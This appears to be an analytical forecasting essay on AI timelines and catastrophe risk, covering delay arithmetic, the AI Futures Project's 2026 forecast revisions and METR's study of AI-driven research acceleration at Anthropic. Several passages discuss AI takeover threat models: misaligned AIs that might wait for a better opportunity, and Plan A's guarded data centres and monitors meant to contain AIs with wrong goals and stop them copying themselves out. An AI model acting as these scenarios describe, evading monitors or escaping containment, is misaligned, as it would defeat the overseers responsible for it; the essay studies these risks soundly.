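A simpler version of the race shows the effect of a delay. Let r be the risk if nobody has solved alignment, and s the chance of solving it in any one year. After t extra years:

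risk = r × (1 − s)ᵗ

| Chance of solving alignment each year | Risk now | Risk after four more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 57.6% |
| 3% | 60% | 53.1% |
| 10% | 60% | 39.4% |

Lifland's probability of catastrophe falls from 60% for a date in the late 2020s to 55% for one in the 2030s, or about one percentage point a year. To expect a four-year delay to lower the risk substantially, a forecaster would need to think that safety research reduces it several times faster than this.

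### What extra years could buy

In his post for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushes and treats as an afterthought. That difference is as large as the 20% chance he gives that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity. It is nearly half of the 44% risk that his numbers imply when other permanent losses of human potential are included.

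Those teams differ in more than time. A company could have four more years and still neglect safety until the last few months. If the delay raised the chance of having the excellent team from 30% to 50%, and the mediocre team were the only alternative, the risk would fall by four percentage points. If the delay left that chance unchanged, this part of the risk wouldn't fall.

Greenblatt's estimates cover an even wider range. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in October 2025, two months after he moved his dates later, compares several levels of political will. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years set aside for safety, and at 75% with almost no effort. In the intermediate scenarios, the US government might secure one to three years for safety, or a leading company might spend a lead of two to nine months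 on it.

Moving five points of probability from the worst case to the best would lower Greenblatt's total by 3.4 points. That is a larger reduction than the four-year delay produced with his 2022 conditional risks. His plans don't depend on AGI arriving late, though a later date might give governments time to adopt a better plan.

Governments may be more likely to act after a disaster. Alexander defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as terrorism did after 11 September 2001 or Covid did in March 2020. He gives a 50% chance of one before the point of no return. Today's AIs fail erratically, so one with an important job might do something terrible before it is capable enough to wait for a better opportunity. But people may be slow to give AIs such jobs, and a company could build superintelligence in a laboratory before they do. A slower path to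 AGI would give weaker AIs more time to spread into the economy, which should make a warning shot more likely.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Together, these forecasts imply about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and 30% by 2035.

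If AGI arrived in 2035 instead of 2031, the chance of seeing such an event first would therefore roughly double. This probably overstates the benefit, because slower AI progress would tend to delay accidents too. An event that kills 50 people also might not frighten anyone enough to change policy. But some of the panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on the scale they were forecasting.

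### Years before AGI and years after it

The research that matters most may be impossible until very capable AIs exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). For many settings of his model, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

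Bostrom was working out the best delay for people alive today, who will die anyway without large medical advances, rather than estimating the risk. Someone who also counts future generations could reach another answer. But in his model, long delays are worthwhile only if safety improves at a moderate pace. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that waiting is nearly useless if safety progress is very slow, and that a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

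A later AGI forecast means more time before AGI, but not more time between AGI and superintelligence unless takeoff is also slower. Kokotajlo sees most of the danger in that second period. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his 2026 view, none of the default paths through superintelligence are safe. If he is right, starting a default path three years later would not make it safe.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a slowdown, called Plan A, that is meant to add time at this later stage by delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

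In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander explains how the scenario uses the decade. In the early 2030s, the United States and China let companies train better AIs under a shared capability limit, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they hold the limit at about the level of the best human geniuses. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs and humans monitor them.

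The plan could supply tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work, which no delay before AGI could match. It depends on the guards and monitors containing AIs that may have the wrong goals. Its large benefit comes from what people do during the delay, so finding an error in a timelines model doesn't justify a similar reduction in a forecaster's risk estimate.

### How a later arrival could be worse

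If AGI arrives in 2035, the world may have changed in ways that raise the risk. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers what might happen if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of that year. AI at the current level or better would have had a decade to spread through society, which should help institutions prepare. But China might be the frontrunner, especially if it could make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project might also have overtaken today's leading AI companies. Whether these changes make the outcome worse depends on how much the new leaders care about safety and how close their rivals are.

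Better technology could also make AGI harder to control. One commenter on *AI 2040* feared that researchers would publish a learning method so efficient that anyone could build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Restrictions on large data centres would then do little. The commenter also wanted to limit the sharing of AI research, and thought any delay was valuable because it might give someone time to find an unexpected solution. A member of the team replied that limiting what researchers share would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

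Another commenter doubted that people would solve alignment without first using technology to make themselves more intelligent. The team replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would be almost impossible in less than 30 years. Even if enhancement would eventually lower the risk a lot, a four-year delay would be far too short for it to help.

A deliberate delay can also become riskier if it lasts too long. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead, so the risk would grow if an agreement lasted much longer than that. Cheaper training would also eventually let small, hidden groups build dangerous AI. But an agreement may not last that long. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last major US–Russian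 nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026.

Kokotajlo suggested that a longer wait could bring a faster takeoff, because companies would have more computing power by then. Whether it would depends on what caused the delay. If chip production or investment slows, companies may have no more computing power when AGI arrives than they would have had on the earlier date. If AGI is harder to build than forecasters thought, companies keep adding chips in the meantime. The December 2025 correction to Lifland's coding forecast included both kinds of delay. Its largest item, less help from AI before full coding automation, could delay AGI without making the world any safer when it arrives.

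## 2026: the dates move earlier again

In January 2026, Kokotajlo said he expected to move his forecast earlier within the next one to three months. He did so on 2 April, and the AI Futures Project's dates kept moving earlier for the rest of the year. These are the team's medians for an Automated Coder (AC).

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
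| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project measures Lifland's April change from a starting point of early 2032, which is a few months earlier than the date he had published in January. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to around mid-2029 and Lifland's to around mid-2033.

### April: a faster trend and a lower requirement

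The team gave four main reasons for the April change, all involving METR's time horizons. It switched to METR's revised test. It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an AC from three years to one.

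In a simplified case where the horizon starts at one hour and grows at a constant rate, it must double 12.6 times to reach three working years, or 6,000 hours. That takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 months at Kokotajlo's new one. Cutting the requirement to one working year saves another six months, so the faster trend makes about three times as much difference as the lower requirement.

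The first three reasons are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the team based its shorter doubling time partly on the revised test and the new models. In January, Kokotajlo had thought the growth of time horizons would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. Three months later, the new models were still on the fast trend, though that was too short a period to rule out a slowdown.

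The team also looked at revenue. By early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Revenue doesn't depend on METR's tasks, so it offers some check on whether higher scores mean more useful work.

Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would automate research sooner than the team expected. The team gave this a little weight. If nobody at the companies thought an AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some of them expecting one must count slightly in its favour.

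The last piece of evidence was the team's estimate that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its own scenario, AI 2027. In the scenario, a company automates coding about two years after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would take about three years, which gives 2028. This method is crude because the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so how well events match its slow early part is weak evidence of how well they will match the fast part.

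### August: extrapolating coding uplift

On 16 August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier and introduced a new method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed engineers up at all, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

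Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so an AC would arrive in May 2028.

The main advantage of extrapolating uplift instead of time horizons is that the forecast date depends much less on the chosen endpoint. The full AI Futures Model has a median uplift of 32 at the automated coder (AC) milestone, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by only three and a half months. Lifland's earlier range for the time horizon that a superhuman coder (SC) would need was one month to 1,200 years.

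The current uplift matters more. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only that one.

| Current uplift | Where the number comes from | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial with developers | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

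Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as close to a lower bound, because METR thought its trial had understated the speedup. He also considered a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was multiplying the output of AI research labour as a whole by 1.7. The multiplier for coding alone would presumably be higher.

The team based the doubling time on Anthropic's surveys, in which the average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey came after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-run trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

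Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The team defended its doubling time by arguing that the growth rate is still right if employees exaggerate by the same proportion each time. METR's first trial is a reason for caution, though, because the developers who took part were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar AC dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

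The team also graded AI 2027 again and found that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story, up from about 65% in April. At those speeds, automated coding would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. One change to the model made very fast takeoffs less likely. It now accounts for a company having to train a new AI before it can benefit from better methods.

The forecasters still disagreed a lot. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with the other two, had a median of January 2029 for an AC, about halfway between theirs. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All of these dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible.

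### METR's study of Anthropic

Less than three months later, the team moved its dates much further, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees on its Anthropic study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs develop their own successors.) The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic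 efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

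That interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier numbers were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before, though he notes that someone who looked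 only at released models could argue this.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was causing most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80%, but said this was very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is a judgement, and the evidence from staff doesn't establish a precise figure. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed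 up as much as its individual employees do.

METR also gave reasons why the doubling might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop this in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

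### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. They did. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

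Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

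British members of parliament then asked for more information. On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that withholding it made the work hard for others to verify.

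Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check. Anthropic's agreement with the estimate adds only a little support, because when METR's report came out, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress. METR's wide access and independent conclusions are a better reason to take the estimate seriously, but a forecaster who relies on it is still trusting METR's judgement more than its published data.

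### From a speedup to a date

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts. They wrote that they wanted to get the post out quickly and that it might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

They first worked out how much of the acceleration came from AI, and got 1.7 times the historical pace. The calculation is probably close to this one. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72:

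1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also comes from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't directly increase by helping with research. If half of normal progress comes from computing power, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

AI 2027 places this speedup about five months later, around April 2027, after the fictional company has automated its coding. If METR is right, Anthropic reached the same speedup with AIs that mostly assist people.

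Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026. The team therefore tried several other ways to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
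| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain itself | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further speedup as AI automates more of the work, so they are conservative on that point. The two dates in the fourth row depend on when AI began to help. If staff reports from a year earlier are accurate, the trend gives December 2027. If AI was hardly helping then, the same increase happened in less time and the trend gives July 2027.

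To produce the last row, the modellers ran their existing model many times, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached a SAR. In the median remaining run, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Under Kokotajlo's January settings, AI reached that level in about May 2030.

That is a big change to accept because of one estimate. The model had given less than a 4% chance to the result that the outside study then reported, so either one may be wrong, or both may be partly wrong. Filtering the runs to match the study assumes that the study is correct. The dates moved later when the modellers also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this implied slower growth between May and November than in most of the runs they had kept. They looked for the reason their model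 had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the starting number. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 gives an AI-driven speedup of 1.24 times, and its high figure of 3 gives 2.6. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. At the low end of METR's range, the speedup at Anthropic would have been about what Greenblatt expected, and forecasters would have had much less reason to change their dates.

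Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so a mistake there could make all of those wrong.

The post nevertheless reported that everyone who worked on it thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a large deliberate slowdown in development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the team's definition of AGI, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, so he moved it about three years earlier in three months. His AGI median had moved later by a similar amount between April 2025 and January 2026.

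### Doubts about 2027

In his post on the new forecasts, Mowshowitz thought the team had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. He argued that when growth is exponential, a small error in how fast it accelerates can change the date a lot.

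He made only small changes to his own forecast. He also thought METR's report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. That is a fair criticism of the team, which had given company researchers' predictions only a little weight in April. But it was reasonable to wait for an outside check on companies that profit from appearing to make fast progress, especially after Amodei's prediction about AI-written code had apparently failed.

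Ramez Naam raises a more fundamental objection, based on company data about real research tasks. If the usual charts overstate what AI can do on such tasks as much as he argues, an index of well-specified tasks could rise twice as fast while AI's ability to do open-ended research, which a SAR needs, improved much more slowly.

METR's study partly answers Naam's argument. METR looked inside a working company, Anthropic, which sped up without faster growth in training compute. If AI were not much help with real research, something else would have to explain that speedup. But METR measured it mainly by benchmark scores. Anthropic may have become much faster at producing models that do well on checkable tasks, which would show that AI helps with one kind of research but would not refute Naam's main point.

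The methods based on staff reports and automation levels depend less on benchmarks, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and the research tasks AI can lead today may be easier than the ones that remain. To settle the disagreement, forecasters would need a measure of how well AI chooses research directions, and the published part of METR's report doesn't include one.

### A nearer danger and a higher total

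The new dates came with stronger warnings. Lifland feared that within three to 12 months humanity "might no longer be in control of our future". Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the practice of training language models on human feedback, predicted very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

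None of these statements includes a new p(doom). Lifland gives a period in which something might happen but doesn't say how likely it is. The event is also poorly defined. As an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained in response, some people use "no longer in control" to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. The period does fit the new forecasts. Three months from November is February 2027, the filtered model's median date for a SAR, and 12 months is November 2027, near the end of the year in which the whole team expects one.

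Earlier dates alone can lead to a warning like this. The next table combines two invented forecasts with the conditional risks that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in 2022. The second forecast puts much more probability before 2030.

| AGI arrives | Earlier view | Revised view | Kokotajlo's risk | Lifland's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 50% | 85% | 90% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 30% | 9% | 75% | 55% |
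| 2040 to 2060 | 12% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 8% | 2% | 50% | 45% |

With Lifland's numbers, the risk from AGI arriving before 2030 rises from 30% to 51%, but the total risk rises only from 56.1% to 58.9%. With Kokotajlo's, the pre-2030 risk rises from 45% to 76.5% and the total from 77.5% to 86.3%. Someone could therefore become far more frightened about the next few years yet be justified in raising their overall p(doom) by only three to nine points.

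An early arrival would probably raise Kokotajlo's risk estimate by less now. In July 2026 he already expected AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028, and people were still reporting his risk estimate as 70%. That suggests he no longer puts the risk from an early arrival as high as 90%.

The November post also gives reasons to think an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one. It says that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. It adds that China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. The new dates should raise the total risk by more than the table suggests if companies would have fixed these problems by 2030, but they only bring the danger forward if companies would have been just as unprepared then.

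A danger can also be close while the risk from existing systems is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its larger study, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the company had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

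Earlier dates might also make governments and companies more willing to slow down, which would lower the total risk. The forecasts leave out this effect, but a p(doom) normally includes it. In September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. By the time White wrote to parliament in December, Amodei had also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If Kokotajlo puts the risk at 15% under Plan A and 70% otherwise, a 16-point rise in the chance of Plan A would cancel a nine-point increase from earlier dates.
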